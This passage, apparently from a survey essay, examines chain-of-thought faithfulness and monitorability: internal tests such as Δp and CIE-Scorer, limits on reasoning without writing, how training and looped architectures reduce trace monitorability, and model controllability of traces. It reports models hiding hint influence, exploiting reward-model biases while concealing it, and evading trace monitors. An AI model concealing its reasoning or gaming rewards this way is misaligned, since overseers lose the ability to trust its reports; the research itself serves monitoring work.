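Wang and colleagues summarise the argument that this kind of agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, a model that recalls the pen puzzle's answer, 39, from its training data may depend on the 12, the 4 and the 9 to recognise the puzzle. If it then writes out the multiplication and subtraction, those steps depend on the same three numbers, so the score would be high even though the model never used the steps.

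If a professor's hint leads a model both to choose B and to write an argument for B, CC-SHAP could give the reasoning a good score even if it never mentions the professor. The test detects cases where the answer and the reasoning draw on different parts of the question, but it can't detect an argument that the model wrote to fit its answer.

### Differences between layers and models

Most tests in earlier sections give a trace one score, while Δp gives one for every layer, and these can vary widely. On the logic questions, Llama's scores averaged 0.15 across its layers but reached 0.35 at layer 25, and neighbouring layers differed by up to 0.3. Qwen3-8B's scores varied less, with an average of 0.64 and a peak of 0.71.

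Wang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness usually peaks in the middle to late layers. That holds for four of the five models on the logic and science questions, but on grade-school maths, four of the five peaked in the first quarter of the network. The researchers suggest reporting either the peak or the average. The average seems safer, since picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the score. For Llama on the logic questions, the peak is more than twice the average.

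Comparing models is harder still, because Δp can't exceed the answer's initial probability. A model that gives its direct answer a probability of 0.2 can't score above 0.2, even if the answer depends entirely on the shared features. This may explain why every model averaged below 0.2 on grade-school maths, where a direct answer is often close to a guess. It may also partly explain why larger models scored as more faithful. On the logic questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.64 and Qwen3-1.7B 0.51. When Wang and colleagues instead calculated how much of the total effect of the direct answer's features came from the shared ones, the two models were much closer, at 0.96 and 0.90.

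### What Δp leaves out

Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, so that any gain in accuracy would not distort the comparison. This is reasonable, and Tutek and colleagues made the same choice for their erasure test. But it excludes every question on which the trace changed the answer, where the written steps most clearly had an effect.

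It also makes a high Δp ambiguous. Suppose a model recalls 39 when it answers directly. When asked to reason first, it writes two correct steps but doesn't use them, and recalls 39 again. Recall produced both answers, so the features behind them would be nearly identical, and removing them would make 39 much less likely. The trace would get a high score even though it didn't affect the answer. Now suppose a second model guesses 39 when it answers directly, but when it has a trace, it gets 39 by subtracting 9 from the 48 written there. The two answers would share fewer features and Δp would probably be lower, even though this trace is the faithful one.

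Recording the activations only at the end, when the model is about to answer, makes these cases hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues argue that the relevant concepts from the trace are already present at that point, and that averaging over the whole trace would add noise. They also say that Δp measures the reuse of important features, and they don't claim to have resolved the question of faithfulness. The results are useful as evidence of reuse, but inferring faithfulness from reuse needs more evidence.

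#### Features that the trace never mentions

Some features that seem to matter have no counterpart in the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe a logic question, translated from Chinese, about the decline of folk art. Gemma 2 9B chose the right option, that folk culture needs protection, both with and without a trace. Its trace discussed the crisis facing folk art and the difficulty of developing it. The middle-layer features shared by the two runs included one for Chinese names written in Roman letters and one for exam-style text translated from Chinese.

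A reader of the trace would not know that the model had detected either of these. The omission isn't necessarily a fault, because few people answering the question would mention that it reads like a translated exam. The trace is incomplete, but it would be misleading only if an omitted feature decided the answer.

The example can't show whether it did. Each test removes all the shared features in a layer at once, so a high Δp doesn't identify which of them mattered. The feature descriptions are also uncertain, because a Gemini model wrote them from short passages on which each feature was most active. These are case studies, so we can't tell from them how often an important feature goes unmentioned.

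Low values of Δp can be easier to interpret, but sometimes a reader can spot the problem without them. In one of the study's examples, Gemma 2 2B was asked what a student should measure to find out which soil is best for a plant. In its trace, the model wrote that plant height is not related to soil type, rejected the other three options for similar reasons, and then chose plant height. The Δp was 0.18, well below the model's average of 0.48 on those questions. A coherence scorer should have caught this contradiction from the text.

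### Detecting unfaithful traces from circuits

Δp measures reuse at a single point, whereas a circuit-based detector is meant to follow the computation from one sentence to the next. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called CIE-Scorer, which works on traces by Llama 3.1 8B in five stages.

1. It picks a few tokens in each sentence to trace. It first drops the tokens that the model found easy to predict. For each of the others, it substitutes a different token, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change.
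2. It builds an attribution graph for each sentence around the chosen tokens.
3. A small neural network condenses each graph into a list of numbers, the *internal* description of the sentence.
4. It averages the model's activations over all the words in the sentence, in one middle layer, to get the *external* description.
5. It links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of description, and measures the distance between them.

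The distance compares both the sentences and the links. In simplified form, it is

distance = smallest total of [α × (difference in links)² + (1 − α) × (difference in content)²]

where the program looks for the matching between the two networks that makes the total as small as possible, and α sets how much the links count. If the distance is above a threshold, CIE-Scorer labels the trace unfaithful.

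The table compares its accuracy with that of a judge model using a detailed rubric and that of CRV, an earlier method that traces every token.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Judge model | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% | Out of memory |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0% | 61.1% | 68.0% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| Biomedicine | 78.0% | 70.2% | Out of memory |

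CIE-Scorer did best on every set, though it still misjudged between a fifth and a third of the traces. Its lead on algebra is uncertain because Shen and colleagues report 5.4 points, the results above give 3.3, and a second table in the study swaps the algebra and biomedical results. The methods also don't seem to have been scored on the same traces. On TruthfulQA, the figures for the judge and the tests that edit the text are all possible with 90 traces, but no whole number of correct verdicts out of 90 gives 78.0%.

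A greater concern is that the distance depends partly on human labels. Shen and colleagues trained the detector on traces that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, adjusting the descriptions so that the distance between them became small for the first group and large for the second. The distance therefore isn't an independent measurement of how far the text departs from the computation. The external description also doesn't come directly from the text, because it consists of activations.

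As with VERITAS, the labels come from people who read the text. The annotators of FaithCoT-Bench, an earlier benchmark by an overlapping team, looked for reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen and for chains whose steps look sensible but don't connect to the question or the answer. A detector that matched their labels perfectly would still miss a convincing trace that the model hadn't used to reach its answer.

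There is some evidence that the internal information helps, since accuracy fell by an average of 10 points when the researchers removed the network that condenses the circuits. Justifications of a chosen answer correlated more with differences in content (0.58) than in links (0.22), while disconnected chains showed the opposite pattern (0.24 and 0.61). This fits the idea that the first kind of trace describes the wrong computation and the second connects its steps wrongly. It would be more convincing if the training hadn't used labels based on the same two categories.

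The detector transferred well between some subjects but poorly to and from algebra, where it usually kept less than half of its F1 score. An evaluator would probably need new labelled traces to use it on a new kind of task.

### What the internal methods lack

The methods in this section cover only small parts of a trace. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four question sets when tracing every token. CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens and used about half the memory, but it has to predict which tokens matter before tracing them. Wang and colleagues avoid the memory problem by looking only at the end of the trace, so their method can't show which steps the model used to get there.

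Sparse autoencoders and the substitute networks behind attribution graphs only approximate the original activations. For Qwen3-1.7B on the logic questions, Wang and colleagues found that the autoencoder missed between 1% and 18% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer. Even a small gap may matter, because a part of the activations that varies little can decide an answer. The graphs also leave out what determines which earlier tokens the model uses, which could be the most important part when asking whether the model relied on a hint.

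This makes a negative result hard to interpret. If a graph shows the model dividing 4 by 5, and suppressing the features involved changes the answer, that is good evidence of backwards reasoning. But the same computation may have taken place in the part that the method doesn't capture, even when the graph shows nothing suspicious.

Outside evaluators still cannot examine the internals of closed models, and even an open model often needs autoencoders trained for it. Wang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested models with at most 9 billion parameters. Developers can apply the same techniques to their own larger models, as the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows, but others have to rely on the developer's account.

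Finally, almost no traces are known to be faithful or unfaithful. Wang and colleagues say that no gold standard exists, and they doubt that people can judge whether a trace matches a computation involving billions of parameters. If they are right, the human labels behind CIE-Scorer are a poor standard of truth. But the accuracy of Δp can't be tested without labels of some kind.

One approach is to build a model whose reasons are known. Researchers have trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and penalised it for mentioning this. One feature linked to those biases was active in all 100 conversations they checked, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text outside a conversation. The model also added unrequested verses to poems, a biased behaviour that the researchers had never directly trained. Suppressing features linked to the scoring system's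 biases cut the chance of this from about 48% to 12%. So an internal method can find a concealed influence when one is definitely there. The explanation was still incomplete, because when the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, a bias that the researchers had trained directly, most of the influence came through features unrelated to the hidden aim.

### Checking text tests and internal tests against each other

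The traced cosine problem shows how the two kinds of test can work together. The graph suggested that the model was working backwards from the user's answer. If so, the steps should change to reach a different answer when the user suggests one, which anyone can test without seeing inside the model. The steps did change in this way. The graph explained how the hint had its effect, and the change of prompt confirmed that the graph hadn't misled the researchers.

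Researchers can also start from the text, using a cue test to choose which answers to trace. The test can find thousands of answers that moved to a hinted option without mentioning the hint, but it can't show how the hint changed them. Tracing them all would take too much work, so a researcher could trace a few to see whether features for the hint feed into the written steps, directly into the answer, or both. Because the hint is already known to have influenced these answers, they are much better for testing a circuit method than reasoning picked out because it looked suspicious.

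Editing the trace would help resolve the ambiguity in Δp. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination for questions the model answers the same way with and without a trace.

| | Editing the steps changes the answer | Editing the steps leaves the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| High Δp | The steps lead the model to features it would also use without them | The model may be repeating its direct answer and ignoring the steps |
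| Low Δp | The model may be reaching the same answer by a different route, through the text | The model may have several routes to the answer, or the autoencoder may have missed the important features |

The readings are tentative because each test has its own errors. For example, a model can repair an edited step, which would put a trace in the right-hand column when it belongs in the left. Resampling the step would reduce that risk.

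So far the tests agree with one another only weakly. Wang and colleagues compared Δp with several other tests for Llama 3.1 8B on the logic questions. Δp correlated at about 0.10 with tests that edit the text, such as early answering and inserted mistakes, and at 0.25 with the erasure test. They consider this unsurprising because the tests measure different things, and argue that using several together gives a fuller picture. That may be true, but tests that measured nothing useful would also correlate weakly, and results from one model and one set of questions can't show which explanation is right.

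The correlation with CIE-Scorer, 0.30, is the strangest. Wang and colleagues present it as moderate agreement, but a higher CIE score means a trace is *less* faithful, while a higher Δp is supposed to mean it is more faithful. Unless they reversed one of the scales first, traces rated more faithful by one internal method tended to be rated less faithful by the other.

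## Why written reasoning and internal computation differ, and when they agree

A transformer computes mostly in its activations and writes out only a small part of that computation, so its written reasoning can easily differ from what it computed. The two agree most reliably when the model can't finish a task without writing out steps, because the text must then contain some of the intermediate results. Recent models seem to rely less on written steps than earlier ones did.

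### How much a model can do without writing

Because information only moves up the stack within a run, a network with L layers can take at most L steps in sequence before it has to output a token. Each new token starts another run, so over a trace of T tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is about

longest chain ≈ L × T

With 100 layers and a 500-token trace, this is 50,000 steps, compared with 100 for an answer the model gives at once.

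The limit applies to steps that must happen one after another, not to the total amount of work, because each layer does many things in parallel. Adding 128 numbers takes 127 additions, but a network could add them in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. Some other calculations, such as squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large number, and repeating this a thousand times, have no known shortcut. So the length of a problem is a poor guide to whether a model has to write anything down. The puzzle about Mia's pens needs a multiplication and then a subtraction, which should fit easily into one run.

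A written token also carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while the activations at a single layer consist of thousands of numbers. The model can still use those activations when it processes later tokens, through attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier parts of the text), but only in layers above the one that produced them. If layer 60 works out a result at one token, layer 61 can use it at every later token even if the model never writes it down. Layers 1 to 60 can use it at later tokens only if it is written. A reasoning trace may therefore leave out much of the model's computation, even when the model needs the trace to reach its answer.

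Korbak and colleagues' *externalized reasoning property* combines the need for working memory with people's ability, by default, to understand what the model writes there. People can understand the trace because models learn from human text and tend to keep using words as people do. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, and further training could weaken the tendency.

### Stored results or a report

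Levy and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning tokens are stored state rather than a report. They resemble a file in which a program saves its variables for the next run, which doesn't have to include an explanation of the program. On this view, a reader can go wrong by assuming that the trace contains everything the network computed, or that its words serve the same function for the network as for a person. In "Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens", the "48" may store a number that the network uses later, while the rest of the sentence stores nothing useful.

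In a separate 2025 paper, Barez and colleagues argued that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation without causal evidence that it matches the computation. They pointed to the cue tests and noted that a model's computation is spread over many components, while a trace describes a single line of steps. Zaman and Srivastava replied that a trace with an omission may merely be incomplete, but their reply doesn't remove the need for causal evidence.

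Kambhampati and colleagues go further and object to calling the tokens "thoughts". Their group trained small transformers from scratch on maze problems. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the search algorithm A* solving it, and the solution. The models often reached a correct path after an invalid trace. The group then trained models on corrupted data, in which each maze was paired with the trace from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on the right traces, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The corrupted traces therefore can't have helped by correctly describing how to solve the maze they were paired with.

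The maze results are good evidence that intermediate text can accompany correct answers without meaning what it appears to mean. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because the maze models weren't trained on human language and so hadn't learned to use it normally. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, mistakes planted in a pretrained model's algebra steps often changed its answers, so the content of the steps clearly affected some of those answers.

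### What training rewards

When developers reward only the final answer, two reasoning traces that end in the same answer receive the same reward. Training therefore favors writing out the multiplication and subtraction before "39" over writing an irrelevant story only if the working makes the model more likely to answer 39.

Training puts no direct pressure on the trace, which is some reason to trust it, but this also means that training doesn't directly reward the model for keeping the trace readable. Earlier experiments found that language models trained on outcome rewards could drift away from legible English, and developers now use far more of this training.

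Developers can also reward the trace itself for being short, valid or inoffensive, for example by using a coherence scorer as a training signal. Korbak and colleagues warn that the trace may then reflect the model's decisions less faithfully, though they accept that such training could also make models reason more safely. Training the answers to please a rater may also change how the model writes its traces, because the same parameters usually produce both. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing traces to users because, although users might notice problems, developers would come under pressure to make the traces look safe.

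Rewarding the trace may do little harm when earning that reward also helps the model earn the reward for its output. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies pairs of rewards by how they interact. In one task, a model tracks a series of coin flips and gives the coin's final state. A reward for writing down the state after each flip should also help the model answer correctly, whereas a reward for never mentioning the coin would discourage the text that helps it answer. The researchers trained models with various pairs of rewards on this task and a coding task, and the classification predicted how monitorability changed. Both environments are simple, whereas real training combines many rewards, and it may be hard to tell in advance which ones conflict.

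Developers can also reward traces by accident. OpenAI reported that it had done this during reinforcement learning and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This is fairly reassuring about one incident, but it doesn't show how much accidental scoring it takes to make a model's traces worse.

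### Gains that nobody trained for

Rewarding only answers can make traces easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, through 800 steps of GRPO that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They trained some versions on one kind of problem (maths, code, science or following instructions) and others on a mixture.

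A judge model then read traces from cue tests, along with tests for sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. The researchers scored monitorability as

g-mean² = (share of positive cases the monitor flags) × (share of negative cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 75% of the others scores 0.60. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. The table gives the gains, averaged over the two models and the tests in science, code and general knowledge.

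| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early, although the measure exaggerates this. It compares the starting model with the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, which scores well partly by luck, and then compares later checkpoints with that peak. The differences between kinds of training data are more convincing because every row was measured the same way. Training on science data even reduced Qwen's monitorability on code.

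Training on instruction following also helped when it came late. Xiong and colleagues took models that had trained for 600 steps on everything else and gave them 600 steps of instruction following. The peak score was 0.639 for Qwen and 0.566 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for training without instruction data. The models with late instruction training had 1,200 steps in total, while the comparison models had 800, which may account for some of the difference.

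Monitorability and ability didn't consistently improve together. For the DeepSeek model, both rose in maths but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. For Qwen, they moved in opposite directions in maths and together in code. So a developer can't infer from better answers that the traces have become more informative.

Higher monitorability also didn't mean that the answers relied more on the traces. Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied responses and to more attention from the trace and answer to the prompt. Attention from the answer to the trace was often lower when monitorability was higher. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model relies on, but the result would make sense if a model that attends more to a hint mentions it more often, whether or not it uses its written steps. The trace would then become more useful to a monitor without becoming a better record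 of the computation. Anwar and colleagues used a reward that targets informative traces directly, which at least doesn't depend on a side effect of other training.

### When an influence has to show

Korbak and colleagues distinguish whether a model needs to reason in writing (*necessity*) from whether it tends to (*propensity*). Most cue tests measure propensity. A model can use the hint that a Stanford professor favours option B within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to mention the professor. Any tendency to do so could change with training or a different prompt.

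METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in August 2025 that traces can be highly informative despite the poor results of cue tests. Its researchers replaced simple hints with clues that the models could use only after some working. The traces then nearly always showed the model using the clue, as the sequential argument predicts. A trace may leave out the influence of a simple hint but still show a long calculation, and monitoring for elaborate plans depends mainly on seeing the calculation.

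Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder questions, which seems to contradict both the sequential argument and Boppana and colleagues' finding that performative reasoning was more common on easy questions. The likely explanation is that a hard question can come with an easy hint. The harder the question, the more work the hint saves, while following it still takes almost no computation. Whether the hint's influence has to pass through the written reasoning depends on how much sequential work that influence requires, not on how hard the question would be without the hint.

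The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from a harmless-looking trace. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms would probably require written planning, but they leave open whether the most serious ones would. Because a harmful act that takes little thought could leave no sign in the trace, they recommend monitoring traces alongside other safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes much the same position in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and also calls for standard tests that would score the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of traces. Those scores should stay separate, because a single "transparency" score could rise just because the prose improved.

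Reading the trace has usually helped monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that, in almost every setting, monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. A later test by the UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite result, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, check records of an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, in a security simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace.

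The reason for the drop is unknown. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A plausible trace may also have made actions that looked suspicious on their own seem innocent. One result from an unknown number of records can't outweigh OpenAI's broader comparison, but it does show that a monitor can do worse with more text.

### Doing more without the text

If a trace is informative mainly when the model needs it, traces should become less informative as models get better at reasoning without them. OpenAI's November 2026 study examined this ability and *controllability*, a model's capacity to change its trace on request. It found that better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase controllability. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies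 for monitorability. Being able to alter a trace is not evidence that a model intends to deceive. Inc. Russia's account of the study notes that, in some of the tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection.

The measure of a base model here is *perplexity*, which describes how well it predicts text before any further training. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

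Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models on its main evaluation data. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and recent models about 45% or more.

Better prediction seems to let models do more reasoning in a single run, probably in part because human authors skip steps. When a textbook goes straight from a problem to its answer, a model can predict the answer well only by doing the missing work internally. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that lower perplexity reliably increases what models can do without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship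 between the two. The correlation is strong, but its implications for monitoring depend on the task. If people also give better models harder work, those models may still have to write down much of their reasoning. But if a dangerous task's difficulty stays fixed, each improvement brings the model closer to doing it with no reasoning in the trace.

#### Looped layers

An architecture can also raise the limit on sequential steps directly. In a model with *recurrent depth*, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one before the model writes a token. A model that runs through its L layers r times per token can take up to r × L sequential steps. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a model that uses 100 layers twice, which might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory.

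In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*, Kahn (2026) describes safety experts' concern that OpenAI had used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, replied that the computational depth of the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At that depth, a single run would still allow far fewer sequential steps than a long trace. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced. We can also infer little from a limit on steps about how well a model uses them.

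Astra can evidently do a lot in one run. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a reasoning trace were 8.6 times those of the next-best model. If the next-best model completed 10% of such tasks, Astra would complete about 49%. It is unclear how much of this comes from the looping. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to more intelligent models, not to architecture. The November study, which he co-wrote, found that some architectural changes play a role in reasoning without a trace, so intelligence and architecture probably both contribute.

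#### Control over the trace

Controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning trace, has changed even faster. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters. No leading model followed the instruction more than 15.4% of the time. Larger models did somewhat better, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. In a small model trained on maths, reinforcement learning reduced the score by more than a factor of ten.

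Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The figures for two earlier OpenAI models were 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March result was accurate for the models of its time but poorly predicted how the next generation would behave.

The November finding that reinforcement learning can *increase* controllability also seems to contradict the March finding. The kind of training may explain the difference. Controllability is a form of instruction following, so training on instructions could plausibly raise it, while training on maths alone might lower it. Instruction data also improved monitorability the most in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. If this explanation is right, the same training could make traces both more informative in ordinary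 use and easier for the model to alter on request. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to judge monitorability from controllability alone.

Direct tests of Astra agree with the proxies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the researchers told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text and rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. Its documentation for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in some tests.

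A developer could use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that such a model is easier to monitor and can match a larger one that reasons briefly, but needs more computing power to run. Companies that serve millions of requests therefore have a reason to prefer the larger model, which is cheaper to run. OpenAI has said it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, but Gizmodo notes that it did not say how it would define that limit.

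## Using the scores together to judge an output

An evaluator needs different evidence to tell whether a model's answer is right than to tell why the model gave it. A proof is correct if every step follows, no matter who or what wrote it, so checking the steps can settle whether the theorem is true. That check can't show whether the model worked through the steps or remembered them from a textbook. To find that out, the evaluator needs evidence of faithfulness.

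Someone who only wants to use the theorem can ignore the second question. It matters when the evaluator has to predict how the model will do on other problems, or when the reason itself is at issue. For example, the loan model that refuses people because of their postcode may sometimes refuse an applicant whom the bank's rules would also refuse. That decision is right, but the applicant still gets a false reason for it.

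A valid argument can still start from a false premise, which could easily happen in a ten-year forecast. For most outputs, the scores therefore change how confident the evaluator is but don't establish whether the output is correct.

### Judging the working as well as the answer

Nwadike and colleagues argue that benchmarks should score a model's working as well as its final answer, because a model can reach a right answer in several ways. They call it *memorization* when the model reproduces training text almost word for word, *comprehension* when it relies on learned associations between words, and *reasoning* only when it searches through intermediate steps, the number of which depends on the problem.

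In one of their examples, the model must name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A person who had never met the term couldn't work it out, so the question mostly tests recall. In another, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a model can pick the option "populated areas" by association. In a third, a preschool programme helped the children in a study, and the model must identify what is wrong with concluding that it would help all children. The flaw, which takes some searching to find, is that many of the other children have already had a different education.

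Which category a question falls into also depends on the model's training. A model that has seen three grade-school maths problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete a familiar pattern. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore differ a lot in how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

The case for reading a model's working is convincing, but doing so is only a partial defence against contaminated tests. A model that saw a worked solution in training can reproduce both the working and the answer, and every step will be valid. Changing the numbers in the question is a better defence, because copied working would then lead to the wrong answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite an earlier study that did this for grade-school maths by replacing the fixed questions with many controlled variants.

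They also say that researchers who offer traces as evidence of reasoning should test whether those traces represent the model's process, and publish the result. They suggest testing this by editing the steps, much as Lanham and colleagues did. They accept that many traces will do badly on such tests, but would rather measure and improve faithfulness than go back to scoring answers alone.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) turns a test of this kind into two scores. The model first writes an intermediate structure, from which a fixed rule determines what the decision should be. Suppose the loan model fills in a form with the applicant's income and debts, and the bank has a rule that converts any form into a decision. Then

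basic score = share of cases where the model's decision matches the rule applied to its own form

strong score = share of cases where the decision matches the form both before and after researchers edit it

If 90 of 100 decisions match at first and 55 of them still match after the edits, the basic score is 0.90 and the strong score is 0.55. The basic score shows only that the form and the decision agree. The model could have based its decision on the postcode and filled in a form that happened to fit. The strong score is better evidence that the model uses the form, although it also falls when the model detects that an edited form contradicts the application and follows the application instead.

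### Combining two imperfect scores

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right, and that a coherent trace accompanies 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. (All the figures here are invented.) When the evaluator sees a coherent trace, the probability that the answer is right becomes

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78

This is only a little above 0.70, because most wrong answers have coherent traces too. An incoherent trace would have changed the probability more, lowering it to 0.07 / 0.19, or about 0.37.

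Now suppose that she also has an internal check, such as a probe, which 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones pass. If its errors are independent of the coherence score's errors, she can multiply the odds. The starting odds are 0.7 to 0.3, and each result multiplies them by the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.5) = 5.6

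Odds of 5.6 to 1 are a probability of about 0.85. If the answer had failed the internal check, the probability would have dropped to about 0.58.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Once the evaluator knows that a trace is coherent, they need to know how often right and wrong answers with *coherent traces* pass the internal check.

| How the errors relate | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Probability that the answer is right |
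|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Partly overlapping | 80% | 65% | 0.81 |
| The check repeats what coherence already showed | 80% | 80% | 0.78 |

All three rows are consistent with an internal check that passes 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. In the bottom row, the check reaches the 50% by failing nearly every wrong answer with an incoherent trace, answers the coherence score had already caught. Testing each score separately therefore can't show how useful they are together. The evaluator has to run both on the same answers, already knowing which are right, and count how often both scores misjudge the same answer.

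Overlap seems especially likely when two judge models read the same trace. It is also a risk with detectors like VERITAS and CIE-Scorer, which use activations but were trained on labels from people who had read the text. Running the model's code or recomputing its arithmetic should overlap much less with a judge's assessment.

The calculation also depends on how hard the questions are. If only 30% of the answers were right, the same two passes would raise the probability that an answer is right to just 0.51. The pass rates would probably change on harder questions too, so an evaluator can't safely reuse rates measured on easy ones.

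A mechanical check can outweigh all the other evidence. Suppose a proof checker accepts proofs for 60% of right answers and only 0.1% of wrong ones. A wrong answer might pass because the formal statement doesn't quite match the question. An accepted proof then raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.70 to 0.999. The increase is this large, even though many right answers fail the check, because almost no wrong answers pass it.

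None of these figures is the probability that the trace is faithful. To calculate that in the same way, the evaluator would need to know how often faithful and unfaithful traces pass each test. She could measure those rates only on traces whose faithfulness she already knows.

### Trying the faithfulness tests on known cases

When Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared measures of faithfulness, they saw that the measures could disagree, and asked which ones to trust. They proposed *diagnosticity*, the probability that a measure gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations:

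diagnosticity = P(the measure ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, to check text-based faithfulness tests. They start with a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and edit two copies of a model, one to treat Berlin as the capital and the other to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good test run on the first copy should score it above the explanation that mentions London. In most of the experiments, they made the edit by adding text to the prompt rather than changing the model's parameters.

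The researchers did this for four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. In one counting question, the model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An edited model that treats the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture still answers 2, but it counts the countertop instead of the grape.

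They tried seven measures on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table covers the five they applied to reasoning written before the answer, and each score is an average over the eight combinations of model and task. A coin toss would score 0.50.

| Test | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Filler tokens | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
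| Paraphrase | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

On the fact-checking task, the filler test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. An evaluator who relied on it would usually be right about one model and wrong about the other, and she couldn't tell which was which without cases where the faithful explanation was already known. Zaman and Srivastava think unnatural text may be part of the cause.

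The paraphrase test was the most consistent measure. The paper says that no measure exceeds 0.50 across all models and tasks, but the paraphrase test does, by small margins. It was significantly above 0.50 in five of the eight combinations. It would still choose the wrong explanation about 45% of the time, which is too often for it to be much use for judging a single trace.

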